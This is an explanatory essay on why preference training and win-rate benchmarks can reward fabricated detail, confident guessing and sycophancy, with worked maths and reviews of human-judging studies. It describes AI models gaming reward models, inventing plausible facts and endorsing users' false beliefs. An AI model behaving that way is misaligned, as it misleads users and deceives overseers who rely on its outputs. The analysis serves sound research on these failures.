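# Preference training that raises win rates while factual accuracy falls

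## Preference comparisons, win rates and measures of factual accuracy

When building a chatbot, developers use preference training to adjust a language model so that it produces answers that people, or sometimes another language model, tend to choose over the alternatives. Developers also rank finished chatbots by counting how often one model's answers are chosen over another's. Both procedures account for factual accuracy only if the person or model choosing between the answers checks the facts.

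Suppose a user asks who a certain goalkeeper of the 1930s was, a man who survives in a few lines of old newsprint. One chatbot answers in two sentences: he was born in 1911 and played for a second-division club, and little else about him is on record. Another returns four paragraphs under headings, with the same birth year and club, then a cup final, a wartime posting and a later career as a coach. The cup final and the coaching career are inventions. A judge who has never heard of the man, and who has a minute for the comparison, picks the four paragraphs. That isn't a stupid choice. The long answer looks like more work, and the inventions look exactly like the facts around them. (Experiments confirm that style sways judges, though not always by much.)

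Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, give a starker hypothetical example. Asked for the capital of Australia, one model answers Sydney and adds that the city is iconic, while another just writes "Canberra". An annotator may well prefer the Sydney answer. In both cases, the training data records only the prompt, the winning answer and the losing answer. It doesn't show which sentences were false or why the judge chose as they did.

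### From choices to training

Training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers by raising the probability of each word in them. The examples may be answers written by experts or the winners of earlier comparisons. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) uses winners. If a winning answer contains a false claim, such as the goalkeeper's imaginary coaching career, SFT trains the model to imitate that claim before preference optimization begins.

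The comparisons themselves need a model of how people choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of answer A beating answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

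The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Adding the same amount to every answer's score for a given prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the scores have no fixed zero point, and no level of score means "true". Any quality that judges reward raises $r$, whether it is accuracy or the use of headings.

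A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual recipe: take the model that came out of SFT, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train it to minimize

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the pairs, where $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser. For the goalkeeper pair, a reward model that scores the two answers equally has a loss of 0.69. Put the long answer two points ahead and the loss falls to 0.13. Put the short, correct answer two points ahead and it climbs to 2.13, so training pushes the scores away from that ordering.

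Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the reward model as a grader. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (usually PPO, proximal policy optimization) makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective has a brake in it:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the chatbot under training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only on answers like those it was fitted to, and because the chatbot may otherwise produce only a few high-scoring replies.

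How hard the brake works depends on $\beta$. The best possible solution to the objective has a simple form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

If the long answer about the goalkeeper scores one point higher than the short one, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of the long answer over the short one by about 7 when $\beta = 0.5$ and by about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$. Real training runs don't reach the ideal solution, but they move toward it.

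Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that one can turn the solution above around and write the reward in terms of the chatbot's own probabilities, as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt. Bradley–Terry only uses differences, so that extra term cancels, and what remains is a loss that works on the pairs directly:

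$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big), \qquad s(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Each step raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. The effect is strongest on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round, and it fades as the model favours the winner more strongly. Because each step acts on whole answers, training on the goalkeeper pair reinforces the invented cup final as much as the correct birth year, and makes the honest remark that little else is on record less likely.

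### Win rates

A win rate is the share of comparisons that a model wins. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, write it as

$$\text{winrate}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[f(z_m, z_b, x)\big]$$

where $z_m$ is the answer from the model under test, $z_b$ the answer from a fixed opponent, and $f$ the judge's verdict, or the judge's probability of preferring $z_m$. In AlpacaEval, the benchmark they were repairing, the prompts are 805 instructions, the opponent is OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and the judge is also based on GPT-4 Turbo. A model scores 50% against itself. Where a benchmark allows ties, each normally counts as half a win.

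A win rate depends on both the opponent and the judge, so "a win rate of 60%" is incomplete unless both are named. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts were circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A) or otherwise inconsistent on roughly 4% to 8% of prompts, depending on the three models compared. The ranking of models can therefore change with the choice of opponent. An opponent that is too strong also makes it hard to tell weaker models apart. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, report that OpenAI's o3 beat every other model on about 500 of 750 prompts, and that the choice of opponent mattered about as much as the choice of judge.

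Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five AI judges compare the same 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models. Agreement between each judge's ranking of nine models and the ranking from the human votes ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Researchers can partly correct AI judges' errors by having humans label a small part of the data and using those labels to adjust the rest. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), raw AI verdicts gave biased win rates that could reorder the models, and a correction fitted on a tenth of the data reduced the bias.

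Total scores are also much more stable than the individual verdicts behind them. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran the default judge of Arena-Hard, another AI-judged benchmark, without changing anything. The total moved by about one point, but 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed. This matters for training because training uses the individual verdicts.

A win rate can change a lot without any change in the model's knowledge. Dubois and colleagues measured GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own default answers. It was 22.9% when the model was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible.

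### What a fall in accuracy can mean

"Worse factual accuracy" has at least four meanings, and studies of preference training don't all use the same one. It can mean lower factual precision, which is the share of an answer's checkable claims that are true. It can mean more false claims per answer, or fewer questions answered correctly. It can also mean more confident errors, where the model is wrong as often as before but gives its wrong answers higher probability or words them with less doubt.

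A longer answer can have a higher share of true claims than a shorter one and still contain more false claims. For example, if a short answer makes 8 true claims and 2 false ones, 80% of its claims are true. If a longer answer to the same prompt makes 18 true claims and 4 false ones, the share rises to about 82%, but the number of false claims doubles.

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
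| Checkable claims | 10 | 22 |
| True claims | 8 | 18 |
| False claims | 2 | 4 |
| Factual precision | 80% | 82% |
| F1 at 20 | 0.53 | 0.86 |

The long answer has slightly higher precision but twice as many falsehoods. The last row is a common compromise score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It treats 20 true claims as a full answer, so recall is 8/20 for the short answer and 18/20 for the long one. The long answer scores far higher, but whether it is better depends on the use. Someone who wants a general picture of the goalkeeper gains ten facts, while someone copying the answer into an encyclopedia has four errors to find instead of two.

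Neither figure measures whether the model answered the question correctly. If the user wanted only the birth year, and the year is one of the long answer's four errors, the question-level score changes from right to wrong while precision rises. The measures sometimes disagree in real training runs too, so it matters which one a study reports.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

The standard measure of factual precision is FActScore (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023). A model is asked to write people's biographies. Annotators or a language model then break each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences that each carry one piece of information, and check each fact against Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports, averaged over the biographies the model didn't decline to write. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an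 automatic version that retrieves passages and has a model label each fact true or false. At its best, the automatic version's average score was within two percentage points of the human one, but errors on individual facts can cancel out in an average.

FActScore's main weakness is that it measures only precision. A model that refuses often, or sticks to a few safe statements, can score very well. Min and colleagues acknowledge this and advise reporting the refusal rate and the number of facts alongside the score. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Core* that models trained to repeat obvious facts, such as that a footballer is a football player or is part of a squad, can score above 80% while conveying almost nothing. Precision also tends to fall toward the end of a biography and for less famous people, so a model may score lower simply because it writes more.

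Checking facts one at a time can also miss errors in how they are combined. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph that mixes up two men called Dick Hanley, a football figure and a swimmer. Every sentence is true of one of them, so the paragraph scores 100%.

A claim marked "unsupported" may still be true. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, audited VeriScore, a later tool that checks claims against web search results. Where two human annotators agreed, the tool was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Counts of false claims per answer are therefore probably too high, especially for obscure subjects, where a true claim may have no web page to support it. Checking the biographies against Wikipedia articles instead of web results lowered the precision of the models that wrote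 at length by about twenty points and changed their ranking.

### Question sets, AI graders and confidence

Short-answer question sets avoid the need to split replies into claims and search for evidence. SimpleQA, from *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), pairs each question with a reference answer, and a grading model marks each reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. The third category separates declining to answer from answering wrongly, but it also produces two accuracy figures that can diverge. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 40 incorrectly, and declines 20. Its accuracy is 40% overall and 50% on the questions it attempted. If it learns to decline 20 of the questions it was getting wrong, the second figure rises to 67% and the first stays at 40%. The main weakness of these sets is that they test one requested fact at a time,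 so they don't cover claims a model adds unasked, such as the goalkeeper's cup final.

TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) has 817 questions that invite a popular misconception, such as what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false. A model that always answered "No comment" would therefore get a perfect truthfulness score, so Lin and colleagues grade informativeness separately. The benchmark is designed to cover only popular misconceptions, so a model could invent careers for obscure goalkeepers without changing its score.

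Many studies use a cheaper multiple-choice form of the test, in which the model writes nothing. Li and colleagues measure the share of questions on which a model picks the one right option out of four or five. But several of the wrong options are often paraphrases of each other, so the right one can stand out. TurnTrout (2025) reported in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% without seeing the question. TruthfulQA's creators responded with a two-option version, described in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*. They found that models performed much the same on both versions and concluded that past scores were probably valid. The new version also contains cues. In *Judging by the cover*, a simple statistical model that couldn't see the question used six surface features, such as negations, hedging and word count, to help tell the new version's true answers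 from its false ones.

Other studies rely entirely on an AI judge to assess factuality and report a "hallucination rate". Chaduvula and colleagues have GPT-4o-mini score each answer's factuality from 0 to 10 and count the share that falls below 5. A rate of 8% on that measure means that 8% of answers scored below 5, not that 8% of claims are false. An answer with one invented cup final among twenty accurate facts might score 7 and not be counted. A judge without reference material is also poorly equipped to detect invented facts about people it has no information on.

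None of these scores measures confidence well. The grading instructions in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), which follow SimpleQA's, mark a wrong answer as incorrect even when it comes with "I'm not sure, but I think". *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) revises the rules so that a reply listing several candidates without settling on one counts as not attempted, but a tentative wrong answer still gets the same mark as a flat one. To count confident errors, researchers have to record the probability the model gives its answer or have someone grade the wording. These two measures can differ, since a model may give a birth year a 55% probability and still state it without hedging.

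## Theory: when optimizing for preferences lowers accuracy

Preference optimization makes a model more likely to give answers that score well. Whether it also makes the model more accurate depends on how accuracy correlates with reward among the answers the model was already likely to give. For the ideal RLHF solution, we can derive this relationship exactly in a few lines.

### How fast reward and accuracy change

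Take a single prompt and write $t$ for $1/\beta$ in the ideal solution. At $t = 0$ the model is unchanged, and a larger $t$ means a weaker brake. The factor $Z(t)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi_t(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{t\,r(y)}}{Z(t)}, \qquad Z(t) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{t\,r(y)}$$

Now take the logarithm and differentiate with respect to $t$. The derivative of $\log Z(t)$ is the average reward under $\pi_t$, which leaves

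$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi_t(y) = r(y) - \mathbb{E}_t[r]$$

An answer therefore gains probability while its reward is above the current average and loses probability once it is below. Let $g(y)$ be any numerical property of an answer, such as its length. The average of $g$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_t[g] = \sum_y g(y)\,\pi_t(y)\big(r(y) - \mathbb{E}_t[r]\big) = \mathrm{Cov}_t(g, r)$$

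If $g$ is the reward itself, the right-hand side is the variance of the reward. A variance can't be negative, so average reward never falls as the KL penalty weakens. If $g$ is accuracy (1 for a correct answer, 0 for an incorrect one), the right-hand side is the covariance of accuracy and reward, so accuracy rises if correct answers get higher rewards on average than incorrect ones and falls if they get lower rewards.

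As long as $r$ matches what the judges prefer, the win rate against a fixed opponent, like the reward, can only rise or stay level, even if accuracy falls. This is because an answer's chance of winning rises with its score, so the two can't have a negative covariance.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the same identity (their $\beta$ is $1/\beta$ here) and apply it to sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's false belief. For a yes-or-no property the covariance splits into two factors. With $q$ as the share of answers that are correct,

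$$\mathrm{Cov}(a, r) = q(1-q)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{correct}} - \bar r_{\text{incorrect}}\big)$$

Whether accuracy rises or falls depends only on whether correct answers score higher, on average, than incorrect answers to the same prompt. Scoring true answers to easy questions above false answers to hard ones doesn't help, because training shifts probability only among answers to the same prompt.

The factor $q(1-q)$ is largest when the model is right half the time and close to zero when it is nearly always right. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the effect nearly disappears when the model's knowledge is firm. This holds under weak optimization but can fail under strong optimization. For example, if a fabrication starts with 1% probability and scores 0.9 points higher than the accurate alternative, the optimal solution at $\beta = 0.1$ gives it 99% probability.

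### An example with three answers

Suppose a model has three ways of answering the question about the goalkeeper. A short, correct answer has a probability of 0.4 and a reward of 0. A detailed, correct answer has a probability of 0.2 and a reward of 1. A detailed answer with an invented cup final has a probability of 0.4 and a reward of 0.9, slightly below 1 because judges occasionally notice the invention.

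| $\beta$ | Short, correct | Detailed, correct | Detailed, fabricated | Accuracy | Average reward | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 0.56 | 50% |
| 1 | 21% | 28% | 51% | 49% | 0.74 | 54% |
| 0.35 | 4% | 38% | 57% | 43% | 0.90 | 58% |
| 0.2 | 1% | 45% | 54% | 46% | 0.94 | 59% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 79% | 21% | 79% | 0.98 | 60% |

Accuracy falls by 17 points and then recovers to well above where it began, while reward and win rate rise throughout. The judges give their highest score to a correct answer, but accuracy falls at first because the correct answers initially average 0.33 and the fabricated one scores 0.9. Early optimization mostly replaces short answers with detailed ones, and two thirds of the model's detailed answers are fabricated. Once the short answer has almost gone, further optimization mainly replaces the fabricated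 answer with the correct detailed one, which scores 0.1 higher. Because this difference is small, accuracy doesn't return to 60% until optimization is strong, with $\beta$ at about 0.09.

Slightly different scores would change the final accuracy. If the judges never noticed the fabrication and gave both detailed answers a 1, accuracy would fall to 33% and stay there. If they liked the cup final answer more and gave it 1.1, accuracy would fall toward zero.

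The dip doesn't depend on the details of RLHF, since it also appears in best-of-N sampling, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. In this method, the model writes N answers and a reward model selects the one with the highest score. With the same three possible answers, accuracy is 52% for N = 2, 55% for N = 3, 62% for N = 4 and 89% for N = 10. Shapira and colleagues derive a matching covariance rule for best-of-N, which replaces the exponential weight with a power of each answer's rank.

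Accuracy can also rise first and then fall. Suppose a model gives one accurate answer half the time and otherwise picks among ten equally likely fabrications. Nine are plausible, and each beats the accurate answer in 60% of comparisons. The tenth is absurd and wins only 1%. In Bradley–Terry scores, the accurate answer is about 0.09 points ahead of the average fabrication, because the absurd one lowers that average. Accuracy rises negligibly at first, but by $\beta = 1$ it has fallen from 50% to 43%, because optimization soon discards the absurd answer and makes the other nine more likely. A reward model can therefore score accurate answers higher on average even though training against it lowers accuracy.

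### Whether the effect is built in

Some writers think the effect is unavoidable. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) calls confident fabrication a structural consequence of RLHF, because raters reward fluent, satisfying answers and "truth carries no gradient". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer et al., 2025) also traces overconfidence to grading that counts uncertainty as an error, which encourages models to exploit the RLHF reward.

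The covariance result implies that if reward were independent of truth among a model's answers, the covariance would be zero and accuracy wouldn't change. Accuracy falls only if the features that judges reward correlate with falsehood in the starting model's answers, as detail does in the three-answer example. The correlation could easily run the other way, since a model may write its longest answers when it has more correct information to include. The theory therefore shows that preference optimization can lower accuracy while raising the win rate, but whether accuracy rises or falls depends on the model, the prompt and the judges.

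Shapira and colleagues found both positive and negative reward gaps. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief (such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure"), and generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest. The researchers had measured the gaps on a different model's answers, so the sign carried over between models.

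The model was instructed to endorse or to correct, however, and its replies may differ from those a model gives unprompted. The share of prompts on which corrections score higher also doesn't determine whether training increases sycophancy overall. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, yet a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic over the full set than its SFT predecessor. Large score gaps on a minority of prompts could explain this result. So could differences between a real training run and the ideal solution, since the theorems assume unlimited preference data and perfect optimization.

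### Guessing or admitting ignorance

So far every answer has made a claim. A model that doesn't know the goalkeeper's birth year can also admit it. Suppose it guesses instead, and the guess is right with probability $p$. The judge catches a wrong guess with probability $d$. A caught guess always loses to the admission of ignorance and an uncaught guess always wins. The guess then loses only if it is wrong and the judge notices:

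$$P(\text{guess wins}) = 1 - d(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.2$ and $d = 0.3$, the guess wins 76% of the time, although it is wrong 80% of the time. Admitting ignorance wins more often only if $d$ exceeds 0.625. In general, guessing wins most comparisons whenever

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{2d}$$

If a judge catches fewer than half of all errors, a made-up answer with no chance of being right still wins most of the time. Even a judge who catches every error favours guessing when the guess is more likely to be right than wrong.

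A reward model that doesn't distinguish right guesses from wrong ones gives both the same score. If guessing beats not guessing in 76% of comparisons, its reward is 1.15 points higher, so the optimal policy multiplies the odds of guessing by about 10 at $\beta = 0.5$ and by about 100,000 at $\beta = 0.1$.

Assuming that uncaught guesses always win overstates how well guessing does, because some judges value candour. If an uncaught guess wins only 80% of the time, admitting ignorance becomes the better choice once $d$ passes 0.47.

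Guessing also moves SimpleQA's two accuracy figures in opposite directions. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions. If it guesses on the other 60 instead of declining to answer, and gets 20% of them right, its accuracy over all questions rises from 40% to 52%, while its accuracy on attempted questions falls from 100% to 52%.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument about benchmarks and also explains why models have gaps in their knowledge. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate the overall pattern of its text, but facts such as birthdays follow no pattern from which the model could infer a missing one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

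Kalai and colleagues also argue that grading encourages guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Abstaining is therefore never the best choice, because it always scores zero, while at least one possible answer has some chance of being right. Even a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of matching a birthday. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a "fair" answer with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, and an unhelpful answer, which would probably include "I don't know", gets 3 or 4.

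Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in each question (not the $t$ used above), give no points for abstaining and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above $t$. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of one point, which is the existing "net score" scheme. Ordinary accuracy has a threshold of zero. A preference judge who catches every error sets a threshold of 50%, like the net score, and one who catches half of them or fewer sets a threshold of zero, like ordinary accuracy.

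Pairwise comparison is therefore no worse for honesty than the usual accuracy benchmark, and with a careful judge it is better. On an accuracy benchmark, a wrong answer scores no lower than declining to answer, even when the grader spots the error, whereas in a pairwise comparison a spotted error loses. This fits the 2025 paper's remark that RLHF and DPO have reduced some hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Many judges would recognize those falsehoods, but fewer would recognize an invented cup final from the 1930s.

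Benchmarks also influence models, though less directly than preference training does. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, an article about the paper, says that evaluations encourage guessing but don't directly cause hallucinations. Developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by their benchmark scores, and caution can lower a score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example from SimpleQA in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong on more than three quarters of them, but its accuracy was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. They also had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed, which reduced both errors and accuracy for all four.

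Training can reward a model for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and gave partial reward for "I don't know". Moderate rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers substantially without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. An automatic checker graded the answers, so $d$ was close to 1.

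### When the reward model is wrong about the judges

So far, $r$ has stood for the judges' true score. In practice, it is estimated from a limited set of pairs, and a model can exploit the errors in the estimate. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the "proxy gap" as the true objective minus the reward used in training. According to the survey, high reward goes with real quality early on, but strong optimization then pushes the model toward kinds of answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, where its scores are unreliable.

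The covariance rule tells us when this does harm. Let $u$ be the score the judges would give and $e = r - u$ the reward model's overestimate. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_t[u] = \mathrm{Cov}_t(u, r) = \mathrm{Var}_t(r) - \mathrm{Cov}_t(e, r)$$

The judges' average score rises until, among the answers the model now gives, each extra point of reward comes with more than a point of overestimate on average. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the standard study of this. It used a larger reward model in place of human judges, and the larger model's score first rose and then fell as optimization against a smaller one continued.

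Over-optimization and the three-answer example both raise reward and can both lower accuracy, but in over-optimization human judges eventually like the answers less. Fresh human comparisons would therefore reveal the problem, and better-fitted rewards would reduce it. The three-answer example has no estimation error, and the judges keep preferring the trained model as its facts get worse, so more preference data from them wouldn't help. If an AI judge misses the same flaws as the reward model, the win rate it measures might rise in both cases.

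### Candidate mechanisms

Undetected errors alone don't lower accuracy. If judges miss every falsehood and are indifferent to everything correlated with it, the covariance is zero. For accuracy to fall, something else has to favour false answers, or training has to change the model in ways the ideal solution doesn't capture. Five mechanisms are plausible, and their predictions differ enough for experiments to tell them apart.

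| Mechanism | How it could lower accuracy | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected errors | Judges give invented detail nearly as much credit as real detail | Larger losses on obscure subjects; smaller losses, or gains, when judges have references, time or expertise |
| Reward for style | Judges favour headings and an assertive tone, which accompany false answers in the starting model | Restyling an answer wins votes while its facts stay the same; the loss shrinks when both answers in a pair share a style |
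| Longer answers | Judges favour length, and a longer answer makes more claims | More false claims per answer, whether precision falls or not; a smaller loss at equal length |
| Unfamiliar facts | Winning answers state facts the model doesn't know, so it learns to be specific without support | Losses after SFT as well; larger losses when the answers come from a more knowledgeable writer |
| Growing certainty | Training concentrates probability on one answer | Worse calibration, even where the share of correct answers doesn't change |

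Style is a likely target of preference optimization because a model can produce traits such as verbosity and formatting more easily than it can improve its reasoning. These traits, which Wang and colleagues call "survivor features", still affect the score after a reward model has reduced many criteria to one number.

Training that favors longer answers can lower accuracy even if the judges are indifferent to tone and the model's first claims are as accurate as before. Suppose the first ten claims in an answer are 95% reliable and the next ten, about less familiar matters, are 75% reliable. Including all twenty instead of only the first ten lowers expected precision from 95% to 85% and raises the expected number of false claims from 0.5 to 3.

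Preference training can make a model more certain of its answers even if reward and falsehood are unrelated. Suppose a model gives a goalkeeper's birth year as 1911 55% of the time and as 1912 45% of the time, and the answers with 1911 score 0.3 points higher because they read a little better. At $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal solution gives 1911 a probability of 96%, though the model has learned nothing about the goalkeeper. DPO can raise this probability further, because its loss keeps falling as the gap between winner and loser widens. Over many such questions, the effects of phrasing may cancel out and leave accuracy unchanged, while the model becomes as certain of its wrong answers as of its right ones.

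## Experiments on how people judge style and correctness

Two of the five mechanisms in that table concern the judges, who may miss invented facts and may reward an assertive or elaborate style for its own sake. Researchers can test both without training a model. They show people answers with known faults, vary the wording, and count how many faults people notice.

In some of these experiments, people choose between two answers to the same prompt, which yields a preference pair. In others, they rate answers one at a time or decide whether to act on an answer. Only the first kind measures preference directly, because a person can trust a confident answer more and still prefer a franker one.

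### Assertive answers and missed errors

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) first examined what a single quality score measures. They collected 900 answers by human writers and four language models to ordinary writing tasks, such as summarizing a news article or explaining how to do something. One group of crowdworkers scored each answer from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked whether each answer contained any of ten kinds of error, including false statements, repetition and refusals. People saw the answers in pairs but scored each one separately, without having to choose the better one.

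A regression then estimated how much each type of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, while factual errors and misstatements of the prompt lowered it much less. This suggests that guessing would score better than admitting ignorance, though the comparison is loose because declining to write a product description is a worse failure than not knowing a birthday. One possible reason factual errors had so little effect is that the people who gave the scores never noticed the errors that the other group had marked.

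In their main experiment, Hosking and colleagues put a hidden instruction in front of each prompt. One version told the model to be cautious, defensive and uncertain, as if it didn't know the topic. Another told it to be authoritative and persuasive, as if it knew the topic well. A third asked for simple words, and a fourth asked for technical language. A fifth set of answers had no extra instruction. This gave 1,500 answers from five models, and additional annotators confirmed that the tone had changed as intended. An instruction about tone may also change how many errors the model makes, so the three researchers checked about 300 answers themselves. The "expert" figures below are their error counts.

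| Instruction | Answers with factual errors, crowd | Answers with factual errors, experts | Crowd's figure as a share of the experts' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

Crowdworkers ranked the first three versions in the reverse of the experts' order, judging the cautious answers least accurate and the assertive ones most accurate. Assertive answers also got slightly higher quality scores, and cautious ones got the lowest. If those differences hold up, people reward a tone that goes with more falsehoods, which is the kind of correlation that the covariance rule requires for accuracy to fall.

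The experts' figures are less reliable than the crowd's. With refusals left out, they correspond to about 6 faulty answers among 48 cautious ones and 14 among 57 assertive ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The crowd's figures rest on roughly five times as many answers. It's fairly safe to conclude that crowdworkers missed most factual errors, especially in assertive answers. It's less certain that the assertive answers contained more errors. The experts also had a hypothesis to test, and they acknowledge that their annotations aren't strictly unbiased.

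The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Crowdworkers then marked more answers as irrelevant or badly formatted too, because a refusal doesn't look like a reply to the request. Hosking and colleagues dropped the refusals from the comparison and found that keeping them didn't change the conclusions much. But the remaining cautious answers differed in more than tone. They tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model claimed to know little about it and described how to make ordinary gin. A reader who marks that answer down is objecting to more than its tone, so the low scores don't show that people dislike expressions of doubt in themselves.

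Complex language didn't hide factual errors the way an assertive tone seemed to. The experts found somewhat fewer errors in complex answers than in simple ones, and the crowd's estimates for the two barely differed. Both traits correlated with higher quality scores (0.68 for assertiveness and 0.53 for complexity), but we can't tell from a correlation whether an assertive tone raises the score or good answers simply sound more assertive.

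A control test by Hosking and colleagues suggests one way tone could affect judgments of fact. They sometimes showed annotators an answer next to a prompt it hadn't been written for. Annotators correctly marked the answer as irrelevant, but they also marked it as factually wrong more often, even though their instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. The bad first impression apparently made them expect errors, and a good one may make people expect none.

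The same data suggest that the training method may affect assertiveness. At a given quality score, Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Command 52B, which Cohere had fine-tuned on preference scores. The two models also differ in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

### The same answer in different words

A cleaner test keeps the answer fixed and changes only the explanation around it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) did this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Each of their 301 participants saw 40 questions, which were multiple-choice exam items or trivia, with answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. Participants saw one answer per question and estimated the probability that it was right.

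With the models' ordinary explanations, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, participants gave the right one the higher probability about 59% or 60% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The models' own internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, so the models had information about which answers were doubtful that their explanations didn't convey.

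If people chose between two answers in the same way, a right answer would score only about 0.4 points higher than a wrong one in a Bradley–Terry model, and a modest preference for some style feature could cancel that difference. This estimate is rough because the 59% figure comes from comparing answers to different questions, while preference training depends on comparing answers to the same question.

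People also overestimated the models' accuracy, at least on the exam questions. But Steyvers and colleagues had selected questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. Someone used to a chatbot that is usually right would overestimate accuracy on these questions without being especially gullible.

In the second experiment, the models opened with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and gave a long explanation, a short one or none. Any answer, right or wrong, could appear with any of the nine combinations. Each step down in stated certainty lowered people's confidence in the answer, with very strong statistical support. Some of the unsure explanations also gave reasons for doubt, so the opening phrase wasn't the only difference. People also trusted long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on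 the model) more than short ones (24 to 34 words), and they trusted answers with no explanation least.

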